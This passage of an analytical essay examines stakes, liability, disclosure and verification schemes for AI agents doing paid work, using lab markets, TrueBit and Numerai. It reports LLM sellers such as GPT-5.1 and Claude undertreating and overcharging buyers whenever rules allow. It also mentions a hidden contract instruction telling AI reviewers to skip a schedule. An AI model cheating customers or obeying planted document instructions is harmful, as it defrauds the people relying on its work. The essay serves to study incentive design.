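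Liability led every buyer to enter the market, but the price did not fall to 5 as predicted. Sellers with a selfish objective or none charged 8, which left the buyer with 2.

Erlei and Meub then ran markets of 16 rounds, 15 for each condition, and left out liability because it had already worked. Sellers cut their prices over the first few rounds and most buyers came in. The table gives the results for sellers with no stated objective, beside the undertreatment rates of the students in the same competitive market:

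| Rule | GPT-5.1 buyers who entered | Undertreatment, GPT-5.1 | Undertreatment, students | Reported income per round | Income with an even mix of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 73% | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| None, with reputation | 88% | 87% | 64% | 20.2 | 12.7 |
| Verifiability | 99% | 100% | 53% | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| Verifiability, with reputation | almost 100% | 99% | 36% | 15.2 | 12.0 |

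The rules cannot explain most of the swing in reported income from 8.0 to 20.2. The cheap treatment adds 8 when the problem is small and loses 2 when it is big. If half the problems are big and nearly every seller gives the cheap treatment, four buyers can't bring in much more than 12. The reported totals imply that about 27% of customers had a big problem in the market with reputation and no rule, but about 60% did in the market with verifiability alone. The last column shows the totals that the reported rates of entry and treatment would give if half the problems were big. All are near 12, the income theory predicts with no rule.

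Correcting for the mix of problems also explains most of a puzzling result about reputation. In the reported figures with no rule, reputation raised income when sellers had no stated objective but lowered it, from 15.2 to 9.8, when they were told to maximise their own payoff. These selfish sellers undertreated every big problem with or without reputation, but the share of customers with a big problem was about 31% without reputation and 53% with it. If half of customers had had a big problem in both cases, income would have been about 10.1 without reputation and 10.8 with it.

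Reputation had a small and inconsistent effect on fraud. It reduced undertreatment by sellers given no objective, but only to 87%. Among sellers told to be fair, it increased overtreatment with no rule and reduced it under verifiability. Buyers did little to punish cheats because they returned whenever the price was low enough. As in the student experiment, buyers could remember only their own dealings, so neither experiment shows how a public record of checked work would perform.

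The objective in the sellers' prompt mattered far more than verifiability or reputation. Sellers told to care about fairness or the combined payoff undertreated between 0.2% and 12.5% of big problems, depending on the condition, and their markets earned 20 to 23 per round. However, when there was no rule, sellers told to care about the combined payoff lost about 1 per round, while those with no objective earned about 2. An operator who wants to make money therefore has little reason to tell sellers to care about the combined payoff, unless doing so attracts customers.

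### Disclosing the seller's objective

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested whether it would attract them. Human sellers could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate these decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In some markets, Claude's prompt was always to maximise the seller's payoff. In others, the seller could pick one of the four prompts described above. Human buyers always saw whether a seller had delegated, and some also saw the objective in Claude's prompt.

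The market did best when sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it. The figures give total income as a share of the maximum, on a scale where everyone staying out would score 27%:

| Claude's objective | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's choice, disclosed | 74% | 72% | 94% |
| Seller's choice, hidden | 52% | 52% | 83% |
| Seller's payoff, disclosed | 52% | 47% | 85% |
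| Seller's payoff, hidden | 51% | 56% | 91% |

Disclosing the prompt changed which sellers buyers chose. When sellers could choose the objective and there was no rule, 53% of buyers picked a selfish Claude if they couldn't see its prompt, probably because its prices were lower. When they could see the prompt, only 11% did, and the share who picked a Claude that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Under liability, the four arrangements did not differ significantly, because buyers had little need to know a seller's motives.

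The disclosures were true because the experimenter made them. A real operator could advertise one prompt and run another, and Erlei expects buyers to disbelieve unregulated disclosures. The sellers also did not know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick a considerate objective to impress them. With no rule, sellers earned most, an average of 1.9 each, in the markets where Claude was selfish and buyers couldn't tell. They earned 1.5 where they chose the objective and buyers saw it.

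Even a true disclosure does not fully determine what the model will do. In Erlei's all-Claude markets, sellers told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the big problems under verifiability. Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability. This is consistent with their instruction, because overcharging leaves the combined payoff unchanged.

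### From the laboratory to agents for hire

The two AI studies each tested one model as the seller, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-5.1 from November 2025, and the models behaved differently. Under verifiability, when sellers had no stated objective, all GPT-5.1 buyers entered the one-round market and no Claude buyers did. A real marketplace would mix many models and instructions. The success of liability was the only result that held for both models and for people.

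The prompts also told the models to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, which might lead them to cheat in ways they would refuse to on a real job. Erlei's markets with human buyers are some evidence against this. The prompt there said that real people would gain or lose money by Claude's choices, and Claude still undertreated whenever the rules allowed it. But the prompt also told Claude to care only about the seller's payoff, so the result doesn't show what it would do for an operator who didn't give that instruction.

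Diagnosis is also easier in the laboratory, where the seller is told the buyer's problem. An agent has to read much of a contract to find out whether it needs a close reading, and may misjudge it. Dulleck and colleagues observe that liability gives sellers a reason to overtreat when diagnosis is uncertain. For example, an operator who must pay for every missed clause might run several models over a standard one-page form and charge for all of them.

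Verifiability is like a proof that the operator ran the promised model on the full text. Even with that proof, the operator could recommend a small model for a contract that needed a large one, and sellers in these experiments often sold buyers less than they needed.

Liability had the strongest effect in every experiment that included it, but the rules of the game enforced it by removing the option of giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, so nobody had to complain, prove a failure or collect any money. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets. A court may be unable to verify the outcome, as when a patient says the pain has not gone away, and the outcome may depend on what the buyer did. If a firm complained that its contract review had missed a renewal clause, the operator could answer that the firm never sent the schedule containing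 it.

In the laboratory market, refunds deter undertreatment only if failures are detected often enough. Suppose an undertreated buyer gets the price of 5 back only if somebody establishes the failure. Undertreatment saves the seller 4, so the refund deters a selfish seller only if the probability of detection is above 80%. If the seller must also pay the 10 that a solution would have been worth, the probability still has to be above about 27%. Below these levels, a selfish seller undertreats just as it would with no rule.

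## When does a stake make careful work pay?

In the laboratory market, the cheap treatment never solved a big problem, so a penalty for undertreatment could only fall on sellers who cheated. When an agent reviews work, a hasty review is often right and a careful one is sometimes wrong, so a stake can reward care only to the extent that careful reviews fail less often than hasty ones.

### The basic condition

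Let q1 be the error rate of careful work and q2 that of careless work. When somebody shows in time that an output is wrong, the operator loses both the stake and the fee, S + F. On average, a careful operator loses d × q1 × (S + F) per job and a careless one loses d × q2 × (S + F). Carelessness saves e on every job, so care pays when

d × (q2 − q1) × (S + F) ≥ e.

In the contract review, a hasty reading saves $4. Suppose that 2% of careful reviews are wrong and 20% of hasty ones. With a fee of $10, the condition requires these amounts:

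| Detection probability (d) | Stake plus fee | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $22 | $12 |
| 50% | $44 | $34 |
| 20% | $111 | $101 |
| 5% | $444 | $434 |
| 1% | $2,222 | $2,212 |

Refunds without a stake would not be enough to make careful work pay here. Even if buyers caught every error, rushing would cost the operator only an extra $1.80 per job in refunds, less than half of what the operator saves by rushing.

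A $100 stake makes careful work pay better than hasty work only if d, the chance that an error is caught, is more than about 20%. At 50%, a careful operator earns $3.90 per review after costs and penalties, and a hasty one loses $2. At 5%, the careful operator earns $4.89 and the hasty one $7.90. A scheme with a large stake can therefore still reward haste if nobody has much reason to look for errors.

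Each job also needs its own stake. If a single $100 stake backed fifty reviews, rushing them would save the operator $200, but at a detection probability of 50%, the operator would lose at most the $100 stake and about $45 in extra refunds.

Deliberate fraud needs a separate calculation, because the gain can be far larger than the cost of a careful reading. Suppose the supplier offers the reviewing agent's operator $2,000 to leave out the renewal schedule. The operator knows the review is wrong, so the error rates no longer matter. If it keeps the gain (G) even when caught, the stake deters it only if

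d × (S + F) ≥ G.

Stake and fee together must then reach $4,000 at a detection probability of 50%, and $40,000 at 5%, which is 90 times what it takes to deter rushed work. An operator can also work honestly on a hundred small jobs while waiting for one where somebody offers a bribe, so a stake sized to the average job gives little protection against fraud.

### What a stake costs a careful operator

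Careful operators also lose their stakes when their honest mistakes are caught. If the stake is just large enough to make care pay, this loss averages e × q1 / (q2 − q1) per job, which is 44 cents for the contract review. The detection probability cancels out because halving it doubles the required stake.

Honest errors cost careful operators much more on hard tasks. Suppose a badly drafted contract leads to errors in 20% of careful reviews and 30% of hasty ones. Honest errors then cost the careful operator $8 per job, and the operator needs a fee of $13 to break even, compared with $5.44 for the ordinary contract. If a marketplace sets one fee for both, operators will refuse the hard contracts or accept only those they expect to get right. Buyers get some of the higher fee back if the scheme pays them the slashed stakes, but not if it destroys them.

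Wrongful slashing, where a judge or panel mistakenly rejects correct work, has two effects. It adds to the careful operator's losses, and it weakens the incentive to be careful, because correct work no longer guarantees safety. If w is the chance that a correct output loses its dispute, the condition becomes

(d − w) × (q2 − q1) × (S + F) ≥ e.

With w at 1% and d at 50%, the required stake and fee combined rise only from $44 to $45, and penalties cost the careful operator 90 cents per job. With w at 1% and d at 5%, the combined amount must reach $556, and penalties cost the careful operator $6 per job, of which $5.44 comes from reviews that were correct. A careful review also costs $5 to produce, so the operator loses money at a fee of $10.

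The stake also ties up capital. If the operator's cost of capital is 10% a year, locking up $434 for a 48-hour challenge window costs 24 cents. A two-year window would let the firm discover the renewal for itself. But even if that raised the detection probability to 50% and cut the stake to $34, locking it up for two years would cost about $7.

Rich operators bear all this more easily. An operator with a hundred reviews open at once needs $43,400 to stake $434 on each. One with spare cash gives up a few percent in interest on that sum, while one that has to borrow may pay many times as much, if anyone will lend to it. Losses also hit small operators harder. With w at 1% and d at 5%, an operator has a 66% chance of losing at least one stake in a hundred careful reviews. A careful firm with $600 in total would probably be out of business by then.

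### The stake as a signal

So far the stake has worked as an incentive for operators that can choose how careful to be. It can also work as a signal that helps buyers identify operators that cannot do better work, however much they stand to lose. A stake separates good operators from bad ones when only the good ones still make money with it.

Suppose a good operator spends $5 on a review and is wrong 2% of the time, while a bad one spends $1 and is wrong 20% of the time. Neither can change. Both can charge $10. Each will leave the market when its expected penalties exceed its margin, which happens when stake plus fee passes these levels:

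| Conditions | Bad operator leaves above | Good operator leaves above |
|---|---|---|
| d = 50%, no wrongful slashing | $90 | $500 |
| d = 50%, w = 1% | $83 | $253 |
| d = 5%, no wrongful slashing | $900 | $5,000 |
| d = 5%, w = 1% | $500 | $463 |

In the first three rows, any stake between the two figures keeps the good operator and drives out the bad one. The lower figure is about twice the stake needed to make careful work pay, because a bad operator stays as long as it makes any profit. In the last row no stake works, because the good operator leaves before the bad one as the stake rises. A stake can separate the two there only if the fee rises above $11.

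The table assumes that operators know their own error rates and have equal access to money. An overconfident operator will stake on bad work, and a rich one may accept a risk that a better but poorer rival has to refuse. A large stake can therefore reflect quality, confidence or wealth.

### The Operator protocol

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, describe a protocol in which anyone may challenge a result and anyone may then challenge the ruling on it:

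1. The buyer publishes a task, which consists of an objective, the input data, and constraints on how to do and check the work.
2. Agents offer to do it, each with a proposed strategy and a bond. The network picks as solver either the first to meet the bond requirement or a random one of those that qualify.
3. The solver publishes the output with evidence for it, which opens a challenge period.
4. If nobody brings a valid challenge, the result becomes final and the solver gets the bond back.
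5. To dispute the result, a challenger posts a bond and presents evidence of an error. The network then selects one or more verifiers, who commit to a ruling before revealing it.
6. The ruling opens a new challenge period, in which another challenger may take it to a new verifier. The process ends when a result or ruling passes through a window unopposed.

Verifiers also have bonds at risk. Shi and Joo suggest a minimum bond for each verifier, plus a percentage of its capital for each ruling. The verifier would lose more in each further round unless its ruling is upheld.

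The protocol depends on its falsification condition. The bond B must exceed k / P, where k is the cost of making a challenge and P is the estimated probability of an error. If a successful challenger receives the whole bond, the expected gain from challenging is then P × B − k, which is positive. If checking the contract review costs $3 and 20% of reviews are wrong, the bond must exceed $15. If challengers also forfeit a $10 bond whenever a challenge fails, the original bond must exceed $55.

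Shi and Joo conclude from this that telling the truth is the solver's best strategy and that correctness is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. They assume that everyone maximises expected value, that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost, and that the falsification condition holds for solvers, challengers and verifiers. They also limit the protocol to tasks whose errors are practical to demonstrate.

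The conclusion does not follow even under these assumptions, because the condition relates the bond to the challenger's cost and leaves out what a dishonest solver gains. In the example, a $20 bond satisfies the condition, but a solver that accepts the supplier's $2,000 bribe and is caught loses only the bond and the $10 fee, so it still comes out $1,970 ahead. The protocol would need a second condition that includes e or G.

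Another problem is that P has two meanings in the paper. In the falsification condition, it is the chance that a result is wrong. When the paper calculates the solver's losses, it is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result, which is close to d. Shi and Joo expect P to approach one as language models improve. That is plausible for detection, but better models also make fewer errors, which raises the bond the condition requires. If only 2% of reviews are wrong, the bond must exceed $150 instead of $15. If solvers never err, no bond makes checking profitable. Shi and Joo concede that challengers may ignore tasks where errors seem unlikely, and they suggest paying some challengers to investigate anyway.

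The protocol suits some work much better than it suits the contract review. For an open-source project, the maintainer would publish the desired change and a set of tests, and the solver would attach a bond to its code. Anyone could then rebuild the program and look for an input that breaks it. Shi and Joo also propose the protocol for audits of smart contracts, with the auditor posting a bond behind its report. But a challenger who discovers how to drain $1 million from a live contract may have little reason to claim a $50,000 bond instead.

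Shi and Joo report no trial of the protocol, so the case for it rests on the equilibrium argument.

### Bonds in "Intelligent AI Delegation"

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes a stake in a much broader framework for handing work to agents. In the first step, called contract-first decomposition, the buyer's agent splits the task until each part has an outcome that somebody can verify precisely. "Find the notice period in the renewal schedule" would qualify, unlike "assess the risks of this contract".

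Agents or people then bid for each part. The winning bid becomes a smart contract that sets the required performance, how it will be checked and the penalties. The contract also protects the operator, for instance by compensating them if the buyer cancels. If an agent defaults, its operator may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. For example, if the agent had bid $10 for a review and the next bidder wants $14, the operator would pay the $4 difference.

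The escrow, stake and dispute period work much as in the $10 sale, except that only the buyer may challenge the output, and the buyer must post a matching bond to do so. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it. If someone finds an error after the dispute period, the operator keeps its stake but its reputation score falls.

Tomašev and colleagues do not specify the size of the stake, and the matching bond makes it harder to choose. Suppose the stake is $434 and a buyer who loses the dispute forfeits a bond of the same amount. If winning brings the buyer only the $10 refund, a challenge is worthwhile only when the buyer is about 98% sure of winning. If the buyer also receives the slashed stake, 50% is enough. When the buyer receives only the refund, a larger stake could reduce the detection probability, because it makes buyers more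 reluctant to complain.

When agents subcontract work, each operator is liable to whoever hired it. If the reviewing agent hires another agent to read the schedules and that agent misses the renewal, the buyer claims from the reviewing agent's operator, which must then recover the money from its subcontractor. This gives each operator a reason to check the work it buys. But every operator in the chain also needs its own stake, so a longer chain ties up more capital for the same job.

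Tomašev and colleagues recognise that all this costs money, so they would exempt short, low-risk tasks. They worry that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer buyers having to rely on unchecked work. They also worry that competing agents would drop expensive checks to lower their prices. They propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for some classes of task, such as financial transactions.

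### Numerai, where the market marks the work

Numerai, a hedge fund, uses stakes under far easier conditions than these. It gives outsiders disguised financial data to build models that forecast stock returns, and they can stake Numerai's token, NMR, on the forecasts. Numerai weights the staked forecasts by stake and combines them into a single model that guides its trades. Some of the forecasters are now AI agents. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports more than 100,000 sessions on the interface that lets outside agents do research, build models and submit forecasts.

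Every forecast can be checked against stock prices within months, so the probability of detecting an error is close to 100%. Nobody has to search for errors or argue about them before a panel.

*Numeraire* (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017) first proposed the stake as a signal, in an auction where data scientists' bids would show how confident they were that their models would work on new data. The auction was meant to make it irrational to overfit, that is, to build a model that matches the data it was built on but fails on new data. The stake is still used as a signal under the current rules. According to Numerai's *Staking*, random forecasts sometimes score well by luck, and a willingness to risk money separates genuine attempts from noise. Anyone may submit forecasts without a stake, but these have no weight in the combined model.

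Numerai changed the payout formula for its main tournament on 6 November 2026. The return on a stake is now

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

where NCORR measures how well the forecasts match later returns and NMMC how much they add to the combined model. A model that scores 0.01 and 0.005 earns 0.08 + 0.16 = 24% of its stake. With the signs reversed, it loses 24%. No stake can earn more than 200% or lose more than 100% in a round. Lost tokens go to nobody, so Numerai does not profit directly from marking a forecast down.

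The unequal limits could encourage gambling. A forecaster whose formula gives +150% or −150% with equal probability would win 150% half the time but lose only 100% the other half, an average gain of 25% without any skill. How much this matters depends on how often scores get that high.

Scoring takes 60 days, and 64 rounds overlap. Someone who spreads 64 tokens evenly across the open rounds has one on each, and cannot withdraw any of them early. Under the previous system, the same tokens backed every open round. Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* explains that in its Signals tournament, one token backed 64 rounds with a maximum loss of 3.5% in each. The possible losses came to 2.24 tokens, more than double the stake. The new system removes this problem by locking separate tokens for each round, but it ties up more capital.

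The fund's assets grew from about $540 million in December 2025 to more than $900 million a year later, according to Hedgeweek. The fund lost 17% in 2023 and gained 25% in 2024, according to Benzinga's *Numerai Secures Up To $500M Commitment From JPMorgan Asset Management*. In 2026 Numerai reported that forecasters had staked more than 1.1 million NMR and that the stake-weighted model continued to beat its internal benchmarks. It also reported paying out $251,232 worth of tokens in March.

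None of this isolates the effect of the stakes. The fund's returns are a poor measure because a large optimisation step comes between the forecasts and the trades, as Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage* explains. An older Numerai post states that people who stake tend to perform better, but gives no figures for this. It also reports simulated Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, of 1.55 for the combined model and 0.91 for a standard machine-learning model, though Numerai told readers not to trust the numbers. The combined model pooled 100 staked models that Numerai had chosen because they worked well together, so the gain may have come from combining many models.

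A better test would compare stake-weighted and unweighted averages of the same forecasts. A user set out to do this in a Numerai forum post, *About the Stake Weighted Meta Model*, after noticing that some models had done very well during a bad period for the fund but had little influence because their stakes were small. Another user dismissed the exercise as overfitting to past data.

Much of the criticism is about wealth. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, a participant complained that people with "more money than sense" controlled half of the combined model. Successful forecasters' stakes grow and unsuccessful forecasters' stakes shrink, but slowly. By Numerai's arithmetic, a model that gains a steady 10% per round and reinvests everything returns about 47% over 260 rounds, roughly a year. That model would need about twelve years to catch up with a break-even rival that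 started with 100 times its stake.

A user in *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath* suggested weighting forecasts by the logarithm of the stake, which would reduce the influence of the largest stakers. Splitting a stake across several accounts (a Sybil attack) would defeat this. In base 10, a stake of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 3, but the same tokens split into ten accounts of 100 have a combined weight of 20.

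Stakes may also reflect recent luck more than private knowledge. *Numerai staking data and patterns (June 25, 2019)* (2019) shows total stakes falling by 77% within nine rounds, from 2,585 NMR to 603. It identifies earlier forecast results as the main influence on how much people staked. If forecasters simply follow published scores, Numerai could weight the models by those scores and would learn little more from the stakes.

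The token's price adds a risk unrelated to forecasting. *Why I quit Numerai* (2023) describes cashing out over $20,000 in lifetime winnings and leaving while the model was still earning tokens, because the price of NMR had been falling faster than the stake grew. In a forum thread also titled *Numeraire*, a user calculated that someone who had begun staking a month earlier, in April 2023, had lost 22.8% to the fall in the token's price before receiving any payout. Numerai plans to offer stakes in dollars, which would avoid this risk but pay out at about a tenth of the rate.

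Numerai also sets the rules, and it changed its main tournament's payout formula in January, August and November 2026. Under the older rules, each forecaster's payout shrank as the total stake grew. A user in *The Un-Meta Model* predicted a score that had once earned 3% a week would soon earn 3% every two months, too little to attract serious modellers. The main tournament no longer scales payouts this way.

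Even when forecasts are scored against the stock market, forecasters have to trust Numerai to calculate the scores correctly. *numerai tournament trust problem bad incentive* (2020) points out that they know how Numerai calculates a score but lack the data to repeat the calculation. The blockchain does not solve this, because Numerai works out the payouts itself and posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The staking program can confirm that a claim matches the list, but not that the score behind it is right.

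Numerai shows that people will stake money on their models for years when an outside event settles every forecast. No one yet knows whether the stakes improved the forecasts. No such event settles the contract review within its challenge window, and there is no common scale for scoring reviews against each other.

### The stake acts on the operator

The condition for careful work concerns the operator's choices, so the argument for stakes holds even though a language model does not own the money and may be indifferent to losing it. The operator can pay for a stronger model, run a second pass over the schedules, hire a checker, or turn down contracts that its agent handles badly. It also writes the agent's instructions, and in Erlei and Meub's markets, instructions affected cheating more than verifiability or reputation did.

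But the stake works only as far as these choices reduce errors. Suppose the model has a blind spot for schedules, and spending the extra $4 cuts the error rate only from 20% to 19%. For careful work to pay, stake and fee together would have to reach $800 at a detection probability of 50%, and $8,000 at 5%. In either case, honest errors would cost the careful operator an average of $76 per job, far more than anyone would pay for the review. A sensible operator would leave the market, which would protect buyers but would not improve the review.

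Sometimes the person who causes the error has no stake. Hidden instructions in a document can take over an agent that reads it. Tomašev and colleagues list this attack among the threats to agent markets. If the supplier hid a line in the contract telling AI reviewers to skip the renewal schedule, the supplier would keep the extra year's revenue and the operator would lose its stake. That risk gives the operator a reason to screen what its agent reads. Once it has done all the screening it can, a larger stake only makes the operator charge more or leave the market.

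## What makes a verifier check when errors are rare?

A stake deters careless work only if somebody checks for errors. If verifiers earn money only by finding errors, and stakes make every operator honest, checking costs money and earns nothing, so verifiers stop. Operators then lose their financial incentive to be honest. Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two co-authors described this problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma.

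Miners on the Bitcoin blockchain race to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. The rules also expect them to check other miners' blocks for no pay, but a miner who spends time checking falls behind in the race. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame this dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin ledger on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

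Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment scheme can make everyone honest if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. If the operator and the other verifiers are all honest, every careful check ends in "success", so a verifier who reports "success" without checking collects the same payment and saves the cost of the check.

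### How much cheating remains

In the simplest case, a cheating operator always delivers a wrong output and a check always finds it. The operator saves e by cheating and loses its stake S and fee F if caught. The verifier pays c for each check and earns a bounty B if the output is wrong.

If operators cheat on a share x of jobs, a check earns x × B − c on average. If this were positive, verifiers would check everything and cheating would never pay. If it were negative, they would check nothing and everyone would cheat. The market can settle only where checking breaks even, at

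x = c / B.

In the same way, if verifiers check a share y of jobs, cheating earns e − y × (S + F) on average, which is zero at

y = e / (S + F).

Suppose a check costs $1 and cheating saves $4:

| Stake plus fee | Bounty | Jobs with cheating | Jobs checked | Wrong outputs that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 2% | 8% | 1.84% of jobs |
| $500 | $50 | 2% | 0.8% | 1.98% of jobs |
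| $500 | $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.20% of jobs |

Raising the stake and fee tenfold without raising the bounty doesn't reduce cheating for long. The larger stake deters operators at first, but verifiers then find fewer errors and check less, until cheating is worth the risk again. Verifiers end up doing a tenth as much checking, so buyers receive slightly more wrong outputs.

A bounty paid out of the slashed stake changes this result, because a larger stake then also makes checking more attractive. But a scheme can't safely pay out the whole stake, since an operator who expected to be caught could challenge itself from a second account and get its money back. Teutsch and Reitwießner's protocol, TrueBit, gives challengers at most half of the slashed deposit. Half of a $500 stake would be a bounty of $250, which gives a cheating rate of 0.4%.

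Verifiers can also find honest mistakes, so a large enough bounty can make every contract review worth checking even if no operator is ever careless. But if the bounties come from slashed stakes, careful operators pay for all this checking with the stakes they lose for honest mistakes. The dilemma is worst when careful work never fails, as when a verifier reruns a fixed calculation.

### Planted errors and jackpots

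TrueBit lets a blockchain hand large computations to outsiders, called solvers. Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected a flat payment for each check, because a verifier could collect it without looking. They also rejected a simple bounty, because nobody would look if errors seemed unlikely. Their solution was a bounty combined with deliberate errors:

1. The solver chooses a secret random number and publishes its digital fingerprint, so that it cannot change the number later.
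2. After doing the computation, the solver publishes the fingerprints of two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. The next block on the ledger, which the solver could not predict, combines with the secret number to decide whether the task has a forced error. About one task in a thousand does.
4. The solver puts forward the wrong answer if there is a forced error and the right one otherwise. Verifiers cannot tell which has happened without checking.
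5. Verifiers decide whether to challenge, and only then does the solver reveal the secret number. Anyone who challenged a forced error gets a share of a jackpot, and the buyer receives the right answer.

A verifier who spends $1 checking each task finds a forced error once in a thousand tasks on average, so the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to cover the cost of checking. The verifier then at least breaks even on average even if no solver cheats, which removes the dilemma. But the income is irregular, and 37% of verifiers would spend $1,000 on a thousand checks without finding a forced error.

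Buyers fund the jackpots through a tax on every task. The tax has to cover the full cost of every check, so planted errors do not make checking cheaper. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. They wanted several verifiers for each task, and expected to pay them extra because people dislike irregular rewards. With about five honest verifiers per task, each choosing tasks at random, a wrong answer would have a 99% chance of being detected.

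If challengers split a fixed jackpot equally, a verifier could open ten accounts (a Sybil attack) and take ten shares. TrueBit therefore halves the total payout for each additional challenger, so opening a second account lowers its owner's income. If the full jackpot is J, k challengers share J / 2^(k−1). With a jackpot of $1,000, one challenger gets $1,000, two get $250 each and three get about $83 each.

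Honest verifiers also lose under this rule. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect solvers to challenge their own forced errors, so a lone outside verifier would usually get a quarter of the jackpot. The jackpot would have to be $4,000 to cover $1 checks, or $192,000 with six challengers. Only $6,000 of the $192,000 would be paid out, but TrueBit caps the jackpot at a third of its fund, so the fund would have to hold $576,000.

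The rule also makes sabotage possible. An attacker can check tasks honestly until it finds a forced error, then challenge from a hundred accounts. The jackpot shrinks to almost nothing, and verifiers who did the work may give up. The attacker can then submit a false answer with less risk of being checked. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that verifiers keep choosing tasks at random and decide whether to stay based on the tax rate and the number of active verifiers. This works only if enough verifiers follow the strategy after losing a jackpot.

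Other readers found two more gaps in TrueBit's rules. Zack Lawrence noticed that a solver could publish its secret number early to show that a task had no forced error, so verifiers would have no reason to check it. Under the amended rules, a solver that does this loses its deposit, and half goes to whoever reports the disclosure. Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that both of the solver's answers could be wrong in a forced error, and nobody would check the second because there was no jackpot for it. The amended rules require verifiers to say which of the two answers they dispute before they know which one the solver will put forward.

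Planting errors is harder in work like the contract review than in TrueBit, where a wrong number is easy to invent and verifiers see only its fingerprint. A planted review has to contain a plausible mistake, or verifiers will learn to recognise the fakes. A marketplace could keep a stock of reviews with known errors and mix them in with ordinary jobs. It could then pay verifiers a flat fee and fine them for approving a planted error.

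Suppose a marketplace plants errors in 2% of jobs and fines verifiers who miss them. If a check costs $3 and a careful verifier catches 80% of planted errors, a fine of $187.50 makes careful checking as profitable as not checking, and a higher fine makes it more profitable. If only one job in a thousand has a planted error, the fine must be $3,750 to have the same effect. At either fine, careful verifiers lose an average of 75 cents per job for the planted errors they miss, so they need a fee of at least $3.75 per job to break even. Verifiers would have a steadier income than under TrueBit, but everyone would have to trust the marketplace to keep secret which jobs have planted errors.

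### A fixed pool of solvers

In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) proposed dropping the forced errors, jackpots and taxes. Their protocol randomly draws two or more solvers from a pool of solvers who have all put down deposits. Each does the whole computation, and they share the fee equally if their answers agree. If the answers differ, a step-by-step dispute game identifies who is wrong, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

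This avoids the dilemma because an idle solver has no safe default, whereas an idle verifier can approve someone else's answer. A buyer of the contract review could do something similar by asking a second agent to write its own summary before seeing the first. This would cost $5, compared with $3 for an ordinary check.

If an attacker controls a sixth of the accounts in the pool, its chance of filling both solver places on a task is at most 1 in 36. With three solvers, its chance of filling all the places is at most 1 in 216. Koch and Reitwießner consider three solvers about as safe as the original TrueBit with one solver and six verifiers.

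Solvers could still save money by copying answers, so the protocol requires each one to mix a private secret into a record of the computation's intermediate states. A solver can't produce this record from the answer alone, and if it lets someone else produce the record, it has to share its secret with them. Whoever receives the secret can then report the solver and collect half its deposit. That threat won't deter a single owner with several accounts, because no one else learns the secrets.

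Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that lazy pools, in which many solvers rely on one member to do the computation, remain a weakness. If that member makes a mistake, they will all submit it, and outsiders have little reason to check.

### Random re-checking

A marketplace can also commit in advance to checking a fixed share of jobs, even if it never finds cheating. In the simplest case, with a stake and fee of $50, checking slightly more than 8% of jobs makes cheating lose money. Verifiers hunting for bounties also checked 8%, but 2% of jobs still involved cheating because the checks had to pay for themselves. A marketplace's fixed checks can bring cheating down to zero for about 8 cents per job. A larger stake also helps here, since at $500 checking just over 0.8% of jobs is enough.

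The contract review needs much more money at risk, because hasty reviews are often right. If verifiers check 8% of reviews and catch 80% of the errors in them, the stake and fee must total about $350 to deter haste, and more than $31,000 to deter the $2,000 bribe. Such rare checks serve only as a deterrent, since a wrong review has a 92% chance of going unchecked.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, similarly argue that Proof of Sampling, a protocol that re-checks a small share of AI computations, needs high stakes and catches few cheats. In their own protocol, which covers the training of machine-learning models, the verifier reruns a random selection of training stages. The random numbers used in training are fixed in advance so that rerunning honest work gives the same result. An operator who skips enough stages to save much work will probably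 be caught. The share of the work that the verifier must repeat falls as training gets longer. Under their formula, it is almost seven times smaller for 1,000 passes through the data than for 100.

Developers already use partial checks of this kind. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model trained over the internet on volunteers' computers, with a validator that scores the updates they submit. Each round, the validator tests some participants' updates on small samples of data to see whether they reduce the model's errors. It runs only quick checks on the rest, and keeps a running ranking so that one lucky round counts for little. The validator gives a negative score to any update that helps more on random data than on the data its author was assigned, since the author may have copied it. These improvements are easier to measure directly than the quality of a contract review.

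Random selection doesn't ensure that the chosen verifier does the work. If the marketplace pays a flat $1 per check, the verifier can report "success" without checking and still collect the dollar. The marketplace then needs planted errors, a second full answer, or some way of judging verifiers by one another's reports.

### Paying verifiers by comparing their reports

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people for reports that nobody can check against the truth. It scores each report by comparing it with someone else's. Paying only for agreement would reward verifiers for not checking. If 2% of contract reviews are wrong, two verifiers who always answer "correct" without checking agree every time, while two careful ones who each catch 80% of errors disagree on 0.64% of jobs.

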